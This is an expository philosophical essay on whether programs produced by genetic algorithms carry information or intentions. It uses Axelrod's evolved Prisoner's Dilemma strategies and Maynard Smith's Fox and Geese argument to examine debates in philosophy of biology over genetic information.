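# Whether a program found by search contains meaningful information or intentions

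## Genetic algorithms and the senses of "information"

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score best, over many generations. The result can be a working program that no person wrote. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether such a program contains information in any sense richer than a statistical one, whether that information amounts to instructions, and if so, whose instructions they are. The comparison between genetic algorithms and natural selection became prominent through biology, where the biologist Maynard Smith (2000), in *The Concept of Information in Biology*, used it as part of his defense of talk of information in genes. Similar questions arise for neural networks, which engineers also obtain by search and do not write line by line.

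*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to find strategies instead of writing them himself. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 point each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Axelrod had earlier held two tournaments for programs that play this game. Both were won by TIT FOR TAT, a very short program that cooperates on the first turn and then repeats the opponent's last move. The genetic algorithm started from twenty random strings of seventy letters, each specifying a choice for every possible history of three turns. Axelrod ran it forty times, for fifty generations each. The evolved strategies made the same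 choice as TIT FOR TAT in 95% of situations. In eleven of the runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than TIT FOR TAT. It managed what no tournament program had, which was to defect at once, use the opponent's reply to find out whether the opponent was exploitable, and return to cooperation with most of those that were not.

If a contestant had submitted one of these strategies, most people would call it the contestant's instructions for playing the game. Since nobody submitted it, does it still contain instructions, and if so, whose are they?

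### One generation, step by step

*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes a smaller version of Axelrod's encoding. A player remembers only the previous turn, so there are four cases: both cooperated, only the player cooperated, only the opponent cooperated, or both defected. A strategy is a row of four choices, cooperate (C) or defect (D), one for each case in that order. TIT FOR TAT is CDCD, or the bit string 1010 with 1 for C and 0 for D.

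Suppose an engineer starts with four random strings and lets each play six turns against each of two fixed opponents. One opponent always defects. The other, a grudger, cooperates until the string defects, then defects for good. On the first turn, every player acts as if both sides had just cooperated. The computer decodes each string by using it as a look-up table. It finds the case that matches the previous turn, plays the choice in that position, and adds up the points at the end.

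| String | Against the grudger | Against the constant defector | Total | Copies in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 0000 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| 0001 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 0111 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The string 0000, for instance, earns 5 points from the grudger's opening cooperation and 1 point on each of the next five turns. Selection here keeps the best two strings, copies each twice and discards the rest. (In the version that Mitchell gives as standard, selection is random, but a string's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score.) Mutation then flips a few bits at random. If it flips the second bit in one copy of 1110 and the third bit in one copy of 0000, the new population is 1110, 1010, 0000 and 0010, with totals of 18, 23, 16 and 15, and the average rises from 12.75 to 18. The mutation of 0000 lowered its score by one point, while the mutation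 of 1110 produced 1010, which is TIT FOR TAT, although neither opponent plays that strategy and nobody entered it by hand.

The computer repeats the cycle, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more. Most genetic algorithms also include crossover, in which two parent strings exchange parts. For example, cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third position and swapping the ends gives 10011111 and 11100100. Axelrod ran forty further trials without crossover. Most of them still did as well as TIT FOR TAT, but they were half as likely as the trials with crossover to produce a population that clearly surpassed it.

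### What the engineer supplies and what the search supplies

The engineer chooses the encoding, the decoder and the fitness function before the first generation. The encoding fixes which case each position in the string stands for. The decoder is ordinary handwritten code that turns the string into moves. The fitness function, which scores each candidate, includes the payoffs, the choice of opponents and the length of the games. The search supplies only the order of the ones and zeros, which has no effect without the decoder. In another of Mitchell's examples, where pairs of bits encode a robot's movements, 1010 makes the robot take two steps forward.

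The fitness function shapes the strings in ways its designer need not foresee. Axelrod scored his strategies against eight representative programs from the second tournament, and the most successful strings exploited a weakness in one of the eight. He cautioned that they would probably do poorly against other opponents. When he kept the same encoding but scored the evolving strategies on their play against one another, cooperation declined at first. After some ten or twenty generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread.

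Neural networks come from a different search, gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. The engineer chooses the form of the network, the training data and an error function *E*, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, the computer calculates how steeply a small increase would raise or lower the error. These slopes make up the gradient, and the computer moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the error, so *w* becomes *w* − *η*∇*E*(*w*), where *η* sets the length of the step. For example, if a single weight starts at *w* = 0 and the error is (*w* − 3)², the slope is −6. With *η* = 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6, the second moves it to 1.08, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. Training repeats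 this process many times, and no person writes the final weights. Gradient descent ordinarily adjusts one candidate in a calculated direction, whereas a genetic algorithm varies a whole population at random. Gradient descent also needs an error function that has a slope, but *Applications of Genetic Algorithms* points out that a genetic algorithm can work without one. Mitchell lists the weights of neural networks among the things that genetic algorithms have evolved, so either method can be used to find them.

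### Three senses of "information"

Whether an evolved string contains information depends on what "information" means, and in two of the usual senses it clearly does.

The engineer Claude Shannon gave the word a quantity. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) he treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and declared its meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting it. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the amount of information in bits is

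*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

This is zero when one message is certain, and it is greatest when all are equally likely. For strings of four bits:

All sixteen strings equally likely: *H* = −16 × (1/16) × log₂(1/16) = 4 bits

Each position a 1 with probability 0.9, independently: *H* = −4 × (0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.9 bits

By the same calculation, a random string in Axelrod's starting population contains 70 bits. *H* depends on the set of alternatives and their probabilities, not on how well any one string performs. If all sixteen strings are equally likely, drawing 1010, which earns 23 points, supplies 4 bits, and so does drawing 0111, which earns 6. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, the mathematician Weaver made the general point that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information.

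One thing carries correlational information about another when the two vary together. Maynard Smith's example is a type of cloud that goes with rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) adds smoke, which goes with fire, and tree rings, from which a scientist can infer past conditions although the tree makes no use of them. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on this notion in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to Jaeger (2004), Dretske's definition is that a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge, and less than 1 given the background knowledge alone. *Probability and Information* objects that every real Geiger counter gives some false alarms, so its clicks would fail this strict test, yet it seems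 absurd to conclude that they convey no information.

In a looser version, correlational information comes in degrees, and Shannon's formula can measure it as the drop in uncertainty about one thing after an observer has seen another. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, on nine in ten days with dark cloud and on one in ten days without. Looking at the sky cuts the uncertainty about rain from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the cloud carries about 0.53 bits of information about the rain. The rain carries the same amount about the cloud, because correlation has no direction. Evolved strings carry plenty of information in this sense. An observer who knows the decoder can predict a player's moves from its string, and can guess at the opponents that earlier strings had to score against.

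Semantic information has content that can be wrong or disobeyed. A forecast of rain is false if the day stays dry. If a dark cloud passes without rain, nothing was false, and dark clouds are just a less reliable sign of rain than they seemed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that when an organism does not match what its genes supposedly prescribe, it is more natural to say that an instruction went unfulfilled than that a report was inaccurate. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths proposed testing for this kind of information by asking whether talk of error or misrepresentation makes sense, and Maynard Smith endorses their test.

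It is harder to say whether 1010 passes. Suppose that a fault in the computer makes the player cooperate just after the opponent has defected, even though the second bit is 0. We could say that the machine failed to carry out an instruction to defect, or that a physical process took an unusual course and there was never anything to disobey. The bits and all the correlations are the same on both descriptions, which is one reason why we can't simply infer semantic information from correlational information. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, writes that theories which try to explain mental content through regularities like that between clouds and rain have had great difficulty in accounting for misrepresentation.

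### Intentionality, intention and function

Philosophers call the property of being about something, or directed at it, intentionality. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives as examples a person's name, a belief about the weather, the lines on a street map and the needle of a petrol gauge. He includes the name "Zeus", which purports to be about someone who doesn't exist. An intention is much more specific. It is a state that commits an agent to bringing something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that intentions play a distinctive part in causing actions, while intentionality is common to beliefs, hopes, fears and many other states. Every intention has intentionality, since it is directed at some outcome, but some things with intentionality, such as street maps, have no intentions.

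Maynard Smith writes that a handwritten program embodies the engineer's *intentions*, and a few pages later that genomes have *intentionality*. Even a successful argument that 1010 is about the opponent's last move, and so has intentionality, would not settle whether anything in the program intends to win.

A map's aboutness also seems to be derived. The blue line stands for a river because the people who draw and read maps use it that way, and philosophers call this derived intentionality. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that no other intentional phenomenon explains, and many philosophers find it only in thought. For an evolved strategy, the question "whose instructions?" becomes whether any content in the string derives from the engineer and, if not, where it could have come from. Writers do not always use these terms in the same way. Maynard Smith denies that a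 rain cloud has intentionality, whereas Dretske (2010), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that information, defined by the lawful dependence of a signal on its source, already has a semantic property of that kind.

One proposed source of content is selected-effects function, the effect of a trait that explains why a selection process kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts, so pumping is its function. On this definition, the 0 in the second position of 1010 has no function when mutation first produces it. It acquires one if it reduces the player's losses against the constant defector and later generations retain it for that reason. The 1 in the third position cannot acquire a function against these two opponents, because it applies only when the player has defected and the opponent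 has cooperated. That case never arises in this player's games, so the string 1000 earns the same 23 points.

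## Maynard Smith's argument from an evolved game-playing program

Biologists say that cells transcribe, translate and proofread genetic messages, and Maynard Smith wanted to show that this vocabulary is more than a figure of speech. He began with a 1997 objection from Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge, who held that a chemical process is not a signal that carries a message, and that a chemical system has no coder to produce one. He answered that sound waves and electric currents carry messages, so molecules can too. The lack of a coder was harder to answer, because a person puts the meaning of a telegram into words before it is sent in Morse code, and no person did this for DNA. He proposed natural selection as the coder, since it had picked the existing sequences out of many possible ones because of the proteins they specify.

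Maynard Smith also needed a concept of information narrower than correlation. A person with the gene for achondroplasia will have short arms and legs, so the gene carries correlational information about adult form. But a malnourished baby will be underweight, so the baby's diet also carries correlational information about its growth. Yet biologists say that genes, but not diets, carry information for development. Maynard Smith thought this distinction was sound, because differences due to genes are likely to be inherited, unlike differences due to diet. He used an example from engineering to justify describing the distinction in terms of information.

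### Fox and Geese

Fox and Geese is a game played on a draughts board, in which four "geese" try to corner a single "fox". Maynard Smith experimented with the "evolution" of a player in the 1940s. He had no computer, but the game was simple enough to do without one. In the version he described in 2000, an engineer who wants a program to play the geese first invents some rules of good play, such as keeping the geese in line, leaving no gaps and staying opposite the fox. Each rule has one or more adjustable parameters, which for the gap rule specify the position of any gaps. A bit string sets these parameters and each rule's weight in the computer's choice of move.

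The rest is an ordinary genetic algorithm, in which every string plays against an efficient fox. Maynard Smith expected this to produce a program that beats any fox strategy, though he thought chess would be harder.

He gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how the string determines the computer's moves. Suppose that three bits give each rule a weight from 0 to 7, and that the computer plays the move whose satisfied rules have the greatest total weight. The string 110010001 then gives keeping in line a weight of 6, leaving no gaps a weight of 2, and staying opposite the fox a weight of 1. One available move keeps the line but leaves a gap and lets the fox slip to one side, so it scores 6. Another closes the gap and faces the fox but breaks the line, so it scores 2 + 1 = 3, and the computer plays the first move. If a mutation flips the first bit, the weight on keeping in line drops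 from 6 to 2, and the computer plays the second move instead.

Axelrod's strings listed a choice for every situation that a player could meet. These strings only adjust rules that the engineer has already written.

### The steps of the argument

Maynard Smith states his argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. If the engineer had simply written the program, it would carry information, or at least instructions, embodying the engineer's intentions.
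2. Nobody who saw only a bit string and the moves it generated could tell whether the engineer had designed it or selection had produced it.
3. So the evolved bit string contains information too, and selection programmed that information, not the engineer.
4. Genomes are like evolved bit strings in the relevant respects.
5. So DNA contains information that natural selection has programmed.

Maynard Smith states the indistinguishability premise in a stronger and a weaker form. He first says that telling the strings apart "would be impossible". In the paper's last sentence, he claims only that human-designed programs are similar to evolved ones and "may be indistinguishable" from them. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since engineers have evolved circuits that do not look designed, but it covers only those evolved programs that resemble an engineer's work.

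Maynard Smith's inference from the handwritten program to the evolved one has a gap. On his account, the handwritten program carries instructions that embody somebody's intentions because of who wrote it. Authorship is a fact about the past, which a judge with only the string and the moves cannot see. The judge therefore cannot tell which string embodies intentions, but this does not show that both strings have what the author gave to one of them. A perfect forgery of a banknote looks just like a genuine note but is still a forgery, because the bank did not issue it. The inference needs the further premise that whether a string carries information depends only on features the judge can inspect. Maynard Smith never says this, and his own definition of biological information implies the opposite.

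Maynard Smith mentions two differences between the strings and genomes. Biology has a coding stage, in which the cell translates DNA into protein, and its selection depends on survival and reproduction rather than success in a game. He considers the difference in selection unimportant. He does not discuss the coding stage at that point, but earlier in the paper he considers a world, imagined by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, with no genetic code, in which proteins serve as templates for their own copying. He argues that the notion of information would be just as relevant there, so he cannot have thought that coding was essential to it.

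A few paragraphs after the Fox and Geese example, Maynard Smith concedes that the analogy between genetic information and a computer program has not been particularly helpful, because genetic information produces biological form in a way so unlike the working of a program. This is consistent with his argument if bit strings and genomes need to be alike only in how they came about, not in how they operate. But then it is odd to rest the argument on what a judge can learn from a string and its moves, since the judge can't learn anything definite from them about how the string came about.

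### The cloud and the forecast

His definition is historical. In biology, according to Maynard Smith, A carries information about B only if A has its form because it carries that information. A black cloud may tell us that rain is coming, but that is not why it is black. A weather forecast also tells us about rain, and it has the wording it has because that wording conveys the news. He expresses the difference by saying that the forecast has intentionality and the cloud does not. DNA belongs with the forecast, since a DNA molecule has its particular sequence because it specifies a particular protein. (The paper actually says that information in biology is of the "former" kind, which would be the cloud's. The sense of the passage requires "latter".)

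Taken literally, the definition is circular, because it defines carrying information in terms of carrying information. He avoids this elsewhere by saying that the genome has the sequence it does because it generates an adapted organism. The test is then whether a thing has its form because of what that form brings about. If heavy weights on keeping in line helped earlier strings to win, and selection kept them for that reason, then the winning string begins with 110 because of what 110 does in play. The baby's diet fails the test, as he wanted, since diets are not poor because poor diets make babies underweight. But the achondroplasia gene also fails, at least as a bearer of information about short limbs, unless selection favoured the gene for shortening them. A doctor can still use the gene to predict a child's stature, but only as a sailor uses a cloud to predict the weather.

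The reworded test is also too broad. A heart has its form because it pumps blood, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing accounts of this type, hearts play no informational role. Maynard Smith's further condition, that something must have evolved to receive the message, would exclude hearts. He denied that enzymes carry information, because an enzyme acts by chemistry on whatever suitable substance is present, and nothing has evolved to receive a message from it. Genes do have an evolved receiver, the cell's translating machinery, and so do regulatory proteins, which switch other genes on or off by acting through matching receptor sequences in the DNA. One of his examples was *eyeless*, a gene involved in eye development. When researchers put the mouse version into a fruit fly and activated it in a developing leg, the leg grew a fly's compound eye. He interpreted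 the gene as signalling "make an eye here", and held that it can do so only because the fly's own eye-building genes have the right receptor sequence.

This condition is a problem for Maynard Smith's leading example, Fox and Geese, because the receiver of the bit string is a computer running the engineer's rules, and it did not evolve. If information requires an evolved receiver, the string contains no information. He probably meant to allow both evolved and designed receivers, since the forecast has a designed or intelligent one. But then the engineer has supplied part of what makes the evolved string informative, so the string is less independent of the engineer than his conclusion suggests.

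Winnie (2000), in *Information and Structure in Molecular Biology*, agreed that the genome literally stores meaningful information. But he thought that Maynard Smith used the wrong concept of information, and that it burdened genomic information with "a conceptual load that the biological facts cannot support".

### A string made by tossing coins

Suppose that someone who has never heard of Fox and Geese tosses a coin nine times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and happens to get 110010001, a 1 in 512 chance. Suppose also that the genetic algorithm has produced the same string. The two strings make exactly the same moves on the engineer's computer, so no judge could tell them apart. If being indistinguishable from a designed string is enough for a string to contain information, then the coin-toss string contains information. It contains none by the historical definition, since no bit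 is there because of what it does in a game, and the coin would have landed the same way even if the string had lost every game.

The two tests disagree about other strings as well:

| String | Does it have its form because of how it plays? | Could a judge take it for an engineer's? |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an engineer to win | Yes, through the engineer's plans | Yes |
| Evolved, and similar to an engineer's | Yes, through selection | Yes |
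| Evolved, and unlike anything an engineer would write | Yes, through selection | No |
| Coin-toss duplicate of a winning string | No | Yes |
| Losing string from the random first generation | No | Yes, if the engineer is bad enough |

The losing string is perhaps the most damaging case, because an incompetent engineer could have entered any row of nine bits by hand. If being indistinguishable from designed work is enough for a string to carry instructions, every string in the first generation already carries them, and selection adds nothing.

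A defender could rightly point out that luck of this kind is negligible for strings of a realistic length. With seventy bits, as in Axelrod's experiment, the chance of tossing any particular string is less than one in 10²¹. A judge who saw a long string win game after game would therefore have excellent reason to believe that design or selection had shaped it for winning. In the Fox and Geese example, though, the history is already known, because the engineer ran the search. The open question is whether a history of selection amounts to information, and more evidence that the history took place does not answer it.

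Biology has its own version of the duplicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument from 2016 by the philosopher Paul Griffiths about two organisms with the same allele, or variant of a gene. One inherited it from an ancestor, and in the other it has just arisen by mutation. Both alleles are equally able to explain how their bearers develop, but only the inherited one can have information that depends on past selection. Griffiths concludes that information of this historical kind does not explain development. The same thing can happen within a single generation of a genetic algorithm, if one string is a copy of an earlier winner and an identical one is a fresh mutation of something else. For explaining why the geese win today's game, the two are on a par. The history explains something different, namely why strings like these have become common. (Swampman, a chance duplicate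 of a human being, raises the same problem for thoughts.)

Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, had earlier pointed to a case in which what a sequence codes for does not depend on its history at all. The DNA triplet CCC codes for the amino acid proline even in a stretch of junk DNA that selection has never acted on, and even when a muddled biotechnologist has inserted it in the belief that it means leucine. What the triplet codes for depends on how the cell works, not on selection or intention. In the same way, the decoder gives keeping in line a weight of 6 whenever a string begins with 110, whether the string evolved or was produced by coin tosses. A history of selection could at most add that the weight is there *for* something, such as stopping the fox from getting through.

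### A Turing test for programs

The philosopher Michelle Little interpreted the indistinguishability premise as a descendant of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Her abstract in ISHPSSB's *Wherein Information?* (2001), a conference session on genetic information, presents the argument this way. The product of a blind optimization program can be indistinguishable from what a conscious programmer could develop, so we are entitled, "with homage to Turing", to call the program as intentional as the programmer and the products of both meaningful.

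Little's version goes further than the original in one respect, since Maynard Smith attributes intentionality to genomes, which are products of selection, and calls selection itself "mindless". But the comparison with Turing provides a reason, missing from his text, for treating things alike when a judge cannot distinguish them. Little herself was not persuaded. She questioned whether the analogy was more than a heuristic, and criticized the idea that natural selection can capture what we think, "scientifically and intuitively", is meaningful in the genome.

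The comparison seems to me to count against the argument, as a reader of Turing might say, because the judge is testing different things in the two cases.

Turing's machine must keep answering new questions, so a machine that was only lucky would soon fail, and one that keeps passing shows a present ability. A duplicate of the evolved bit string made by coin tosses needs luck only when it is made. Once it exists, it wins as reliably as the evolved string does. Passing the test therefore shows that a string plays well, which nobody disputed, but doesn't show whether anything programmed it.

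### The definition without the indistinguishability premise

The argument is simpler if it relies only on the historical definition. Under that definition, something carries information if it has its form because of what that form does through a suitable receiver. Evolved strings and genomes meet this condition, so they carry information. The coin-toss duplicate plays well but does not meet it, so the duplicate carries no information of this kind and is not a counterexample.

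Griffiths restates the analogy roughly as follows, without mentioning indistinguishability. A selected program's function is to perform the task the programmer selected it for. Similarly, a successful gene's function is to produce the developmental outcomes natural selection favoured it for, and the gene is about those outcomes. For example, selection has favoured a defective haemoglobin gene in some human populations because it sometimes confers resistance to malaria, so on this view the gene carries information about malaria resistance. Griffiths explains this view without endorsing it, and objects that inherited factors other than genes satisfy it too. Both he and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connect it with teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, usually its selected-effects function.

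This version is valid, but it depends entirely on the definition. A forecast has its wording because a forecaster, or somebody who programmed a computer to make forecasts, wanted to tell people about the weather, whereas a winning string has its bits because strings with other bits lost. The definition covers both cases with the word "because", and a critic can fairly ask why a history with no understanding in it should confer what the forecaster's understanding confers. The handwritten program was meant to answer that question, but only if the evolved program was indistinguishable from it. Without that link, the definition can still be a reasonable proposal about how biologists should use the word "information", and it does separate genes from clouds and diets. It would take a separate argument to show that the evolved string contains instructions in the same sense as the engineer's own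 program.

### Where the rules come from

Maynard Smith acknowledges a weakness of his models: they do not explain where the "rules" come from. He admits that success in the engineering case depends on how ingeniously the engineer chose them.

The admission matters more than he allows. The evolved string and the one the engineer might have written run on the same handwritten rules and use the same encoding, which the engineer devised. The engineer could therefore have typed in any string that the search can find, so it is hardly surprising that a judge can't tell an evolved string from a written one. The rules also contain all the references to lines, gaps and foxes. Without them, 110 is just a number, and it concerns keeping in line only because the engineer assigned those three bits to that rule. "Programmed by selection, and not by the engineer" fairly describes the settings, but not the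 whole program.

In biology, some of the rules are laws of physics and chemistry, so organisms do not have to evolve a rule for how a chain of amino acids folds. Maynard Smith adds higher-level rules that depend on facts about cells. Cells divide repeatedly, each with a complete genome, and they can signal to their neighbours. Genes can switch other genes on or off, and a dividing cell can pass the state of these switches to its daughters. He thought developmental biology should identify such rules and the regulatory genes that set their parameters. No engineer wrote any of these rules, so if genomes do carry instructions, they are a much clearer case of instructions without an author than the Fox and Geese program, in which an engineer supplied everything except the settings.

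## Objections from philosophers of biology

Maynard Smith's paper drew comments in the same year from Sterelny, Godfrey-Smith and Sahotra Sarkar, and a longer critique from Griffiths. In *Information, Arbitrariness, and Selection* (2000), Godfrey-Smith agreed that philosophers should examine the language of information in biology, and asked what theoretical commitments, if any, come with it. Much of the dispute was about whether a history of selection gives genes a kind of information that other causes of development lack. The critics took their examples from cells, but most of those examples have a counterpart in Fox and Geese.

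### Parity between the string and its surroundings

Griffiths objects that any workable definition of information applies to non-genetic causes of development as well as to genes, a claim philosophers call the parity thesis. *The transmission sense of information* (Bergstrom and Rosvall 2008) rejects the thesis but illustrates the reasoning behind it with the example of a television. A viewer treats the football broadcast as the signal and a crow on the aerial as interference. A repairman tunes the same set to a fixed test pattern and uses the distortions to learn what is wrong with the reception, so what counts as the signal seems to depend on what somebody wants to know.

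Maynard Smith's diagram of Fox and Geese places the information in the bit string and labels the computer and its rules "channel conditions". But an engineer looking for a fault could use the string as a test pattern to find out whether the decoder reads each group of three bits from left to right or from right to left. The string 110010001 gives the three rules weights of 6, 2 and 1 if read from left to right, and 3, 2 and 4 if read from right to left. In the position from the earlier example, one move keeps the geese in line, while the other closes the gap and faces the fox. The computer chooses the first move, by 6 to 3, if the decoder reads from left to right, and the second, also by 6 to 3, if it reads from right to left. If both directions are equally likely, the move gives the engineer one bit of information about the decoder. Correlation therefore gives no reason to place the information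 in the string rather than in the machinery that reads it.

Maynard Smith accepted this point about correlation, and relied on selection to distinguish genes from the environment. He classed environmental fluctuations as noise. He pointed out that people who tan in strong sunlight inherit a genetic mechanism that produces the dark pigment, not the pigment itself.

That answer deals with sunshine and poor diets, but selection has shaped more than genes. Cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, a process called methylation, and the tags affect which genes a cell uses. Some tag patterns pass from parent to offspring. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, cite a review that found inheritance of this general kind lasting up to three generations in humans and up to eight in other animals. They also describe rats whose licking and grooming produces methylation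 patterns in their pups' brains. These patterns incline the female pups, once grown, to lick and groom their own young in the same way.

Sterelny (2000), in *The "Genetic Program" Program*, describes a butterfly that lays her eggs on the kind of plant she hatched on, which makes her offspring resemble her more than they otherwise would. If earlier butterflies prospered because their mothers chose that plant, the choice has a history much like a gene's. Sterelny did not conclude that genes lack semantic information. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Information in Biology*, Sterelny and two colleagues had argued in 1996 that genes represent the outcomes they evolved to produce, and that non-genetic factors with the same sort of history and role do too.

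Maynard Smith would have no reason to deny that the decoder in Fox and Geese carries information if it, too, had been through selection. The engineer could keep the reading direction in a settings file, which the algorithm copies along with each string and occasionally changes. A string that wins when read in one direction may well lose in the other, so the winners would pass on particular pairings of string and direction. The setting, like the string, would then have its value because of how the geese play. The same argument applies to the rules if the algorithm can add, delete and rewrite them.

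Griffiths is right that selection can put information outside the string. In the original Fox and Geese, however, the algorithm varies only the string, so his objection does not refute Maynard Smith's claim about that string. But the handwritten rules also pass Maynard Smith's historical test, because the engineer included "don't leave gaps" for its effect on play. "Programmed by selection" describes where the string's information came from, but that origin does not make it a different kind of information from what is in the rules.

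Biology resembles the modified program more than the original. Maynard Smith himself noted that the genome codes for its own translating machinery, and that mutations can change which amino acid a triplet stands for, with fatal results. Bergstrom and Rosvall describe the present genetic code as a one-in-a-million arrangement, in which common translation errors tend to substitute a chemically similar amino acid, and they credit natural selection with this. If they are right, selection shaped the decoder too.

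Bergstrom and Rosvall answer the parity objection by looking at inheritance instead of development. In their "transmission sense", an object conveys information if its function is to reduce an observer's uncertainty by means of its sequence. Someone who burns a song onto a disc encodes it the same way whether she mails the disc to a friend or keeps it. They regard the passage of genes from parent to offspring as transmission of this kind, and the making of a body from genes as only decoding. The surrounding temperature conveys no information in this sense, since parents do not transmit it. Cell membranes do pass between generations, but they are weak candidates because storing information is not their main function and they can hold little of it. Methylation tags qualify, which Bergstrom and Rosvall readily accept, since they never meant to claim that only genes convey information.

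They also claim that selection, not the observer, determines which part of a living system is the source and which is the channel, because selection acts on heritable variation. This is true in Fox and Geese once the search is running. But the engineer decided beforehand that the algorithm would vary the string and not the rules, so the boundary between source and channel is both a real feature of the experiment and the engineer's choice.

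### Coding in a string that nobody selected

If a triplet in junk DNA and a string produced by coin tosses can both code for something, perhaps coding could justify saying that they contain information, regardless of how they arose.

Godfrey-Smith thinks genes contain meaningful information, but only about the order of amino acids in a protein. Genes code for this order because cells follow a regular rule that matches one kind of molecule to a quite different kind, triplet by triplet. A gene can also reliably affect an animal's shape or behaviour, but it carries only correlational information about these traits, as the environment does.

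The program's bits likewise code only for weights. The strings 110010001 and 110111111 both begin with 110, which gives keeping in line a weight of 6. Yet in our position the first string keeps the line, while the second abandons it because abandoning it scores 14 and keeping it scores 6. So 110 does not code for a move, and still less for winning, which also depends on the fox.

Stotz and Griffiths propose a measure for this kind of relation called causal specificity, the information that interventions on a cause carry about its effect. If an engineer sets all nine bits by tossing coins, the bits determine the three weights exactly, so the string has 9 bits of specificity for the weights. It has only about 0.64 bits for the choice between the two moves in our position, because 428 of the 512 possible strings lead to the second move (if the computer resolves ties in that move's favour). Unlike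 correlation, this measure has a direction. Overwriting a weight in the computer's memory does not change the string, so the weights have no specificity for the bits. The calculation does not depend on history. Stotz and Griffiths call specificity for the sequence of a biological molecule "Crick information", after Francis Crick, who in 1958 used "information" to mean the precise determination of sequence.

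Sarkar was sceptical even about coding. In animals and plants, cells cut stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene before they make a protein from it, and they can often splice the rest in more than one way. Sarkar argued in 1996 that complications like this prevent biologists from using the code to predict amino acid sequences. Maynard Smith replied in his paper that this was "seriously misleading", since biologists make such predictions all the time. He agreed with Sarkar that the coding analogy had led Crick to one clever but false hypothesis, but added that it had also led to the discovery that cells read DNA three bases at a time.

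A Fox and Geese program would raise the same question if its decoder swapped the second and third weights whenever the fox was near the edge of the board. The string 110010001 would then give weights of 6, 2 and 1 in the middle of the board and 6, 1 and 2 near the edge. Each group of bits would still code for a number, which supports Maynard Smith, but nobody could tell from the string alone which rule got which weight. The board would help to fix the weights, much as Stotz and Griffiths hold that the environment helps to determine how cells splice RNA.

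Coding was also proposed as a way to repair the appeal to function, which was too broad because it would count hearts as carrying meaningful information. Godfrey-Smith makes the same objection with legs, which "are for walking, but they do not represent walking." Besides his condition about evolved receivers, Maynard Smith distinguished genes from legs by arguing that genes are symbols, whose form doesn't determine what they stand for. He took the idea from the biologist Jacques Monod. In bacteria, a protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose binds to it and changes its shape. Lactose binds at a different site from the one that attaches to the DNA, so in principle another molecule could have unblocked the genes. Similarly, the triplet CAC stands for histidine, but no chemical law prevents it from standing for glycine. The 110 in Fox and Geese is arbitrary in the same way,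 because it could have set the weight of any rule. A leg is not, because its shape has to suit walking.

Godfrey-Smith answers that almost any causal connection looks arbitrary if we ignore enough steps in between. Every step from the bits to the move is ordinary electronics, and the link between 110 and keeping in line seems conventional only when we leave out the decoder.

Bergstrom and Rosvall point out that arbitrariness is useful because it leaves room to choose a better code. Morse code uses a single dot for E and four signals for Q, which makes ordinary English quicker to send. Similarly, an engineer who expects the gap rule to need fine tuning could give it five of the nine bits and the other two rules two bits each. Godfrey-Smith's imaginary world of self-copying proteins offers no such freedom, so Bergstrom and Rosvall, unlike Maynard Smith, treat its lack of a code as a deep difference.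 But a code can be efficient whatever its messages mean, so the freedom to choose a code does not resolve the objection about legs.

### Identical strings with different histories

Griffiths's objection about two identical alleles, one inherited and one newly mutated, also applies to identical alleles that have both been through selection. Stotz and Griffiths point out that, on the historical view, identical genes carry different information if selection favoured them for different reasons, even though they affect development in the same way.

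Suppose one engineer scores the geese on how often they trap the fox. Another wants long games, so she scores them on how many moves each game lasts. Both searches happen to arrive at the same string, 110010001. On the historical view, the string is for trapping the fox in the first engineer's program and for prolonging the game in the second's. Yet the two programs make the same move in every position. The bits, the decoder and the state of the board fully explain why the geese stayed in line on the twelfth move.

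Another objection is that the historical view makes genetic information appear too late. Selection can act only once heredity exists, and biologists usually take heredity to involve the transmission of genetic information. But on the historical view, there is no genetic information about a new trait when it first appears, just as a newly mutated bit has no function at first.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has the most developed account of inherited information, and it offers a partial reply. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* explains that many causes of development carry correlational information, but genes are "supposed to" carry it, in a sense based on evolutionary function. Under his conditions, which Stotz and Griffiths quote in full, there must be a consumer that responds to different signals with different outputs, each with its own evolutionary function. The signal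 must correlate with some condition in the world, and that correlation must help to explain why the system exists today. The condition must also be the one that the output needs to succeed. Stotz and Griffiths apply a simplified version to water fleas, which grow armour if they meet chemical traces of predators during development. On this account, the mechanism carries information about the need for armour.

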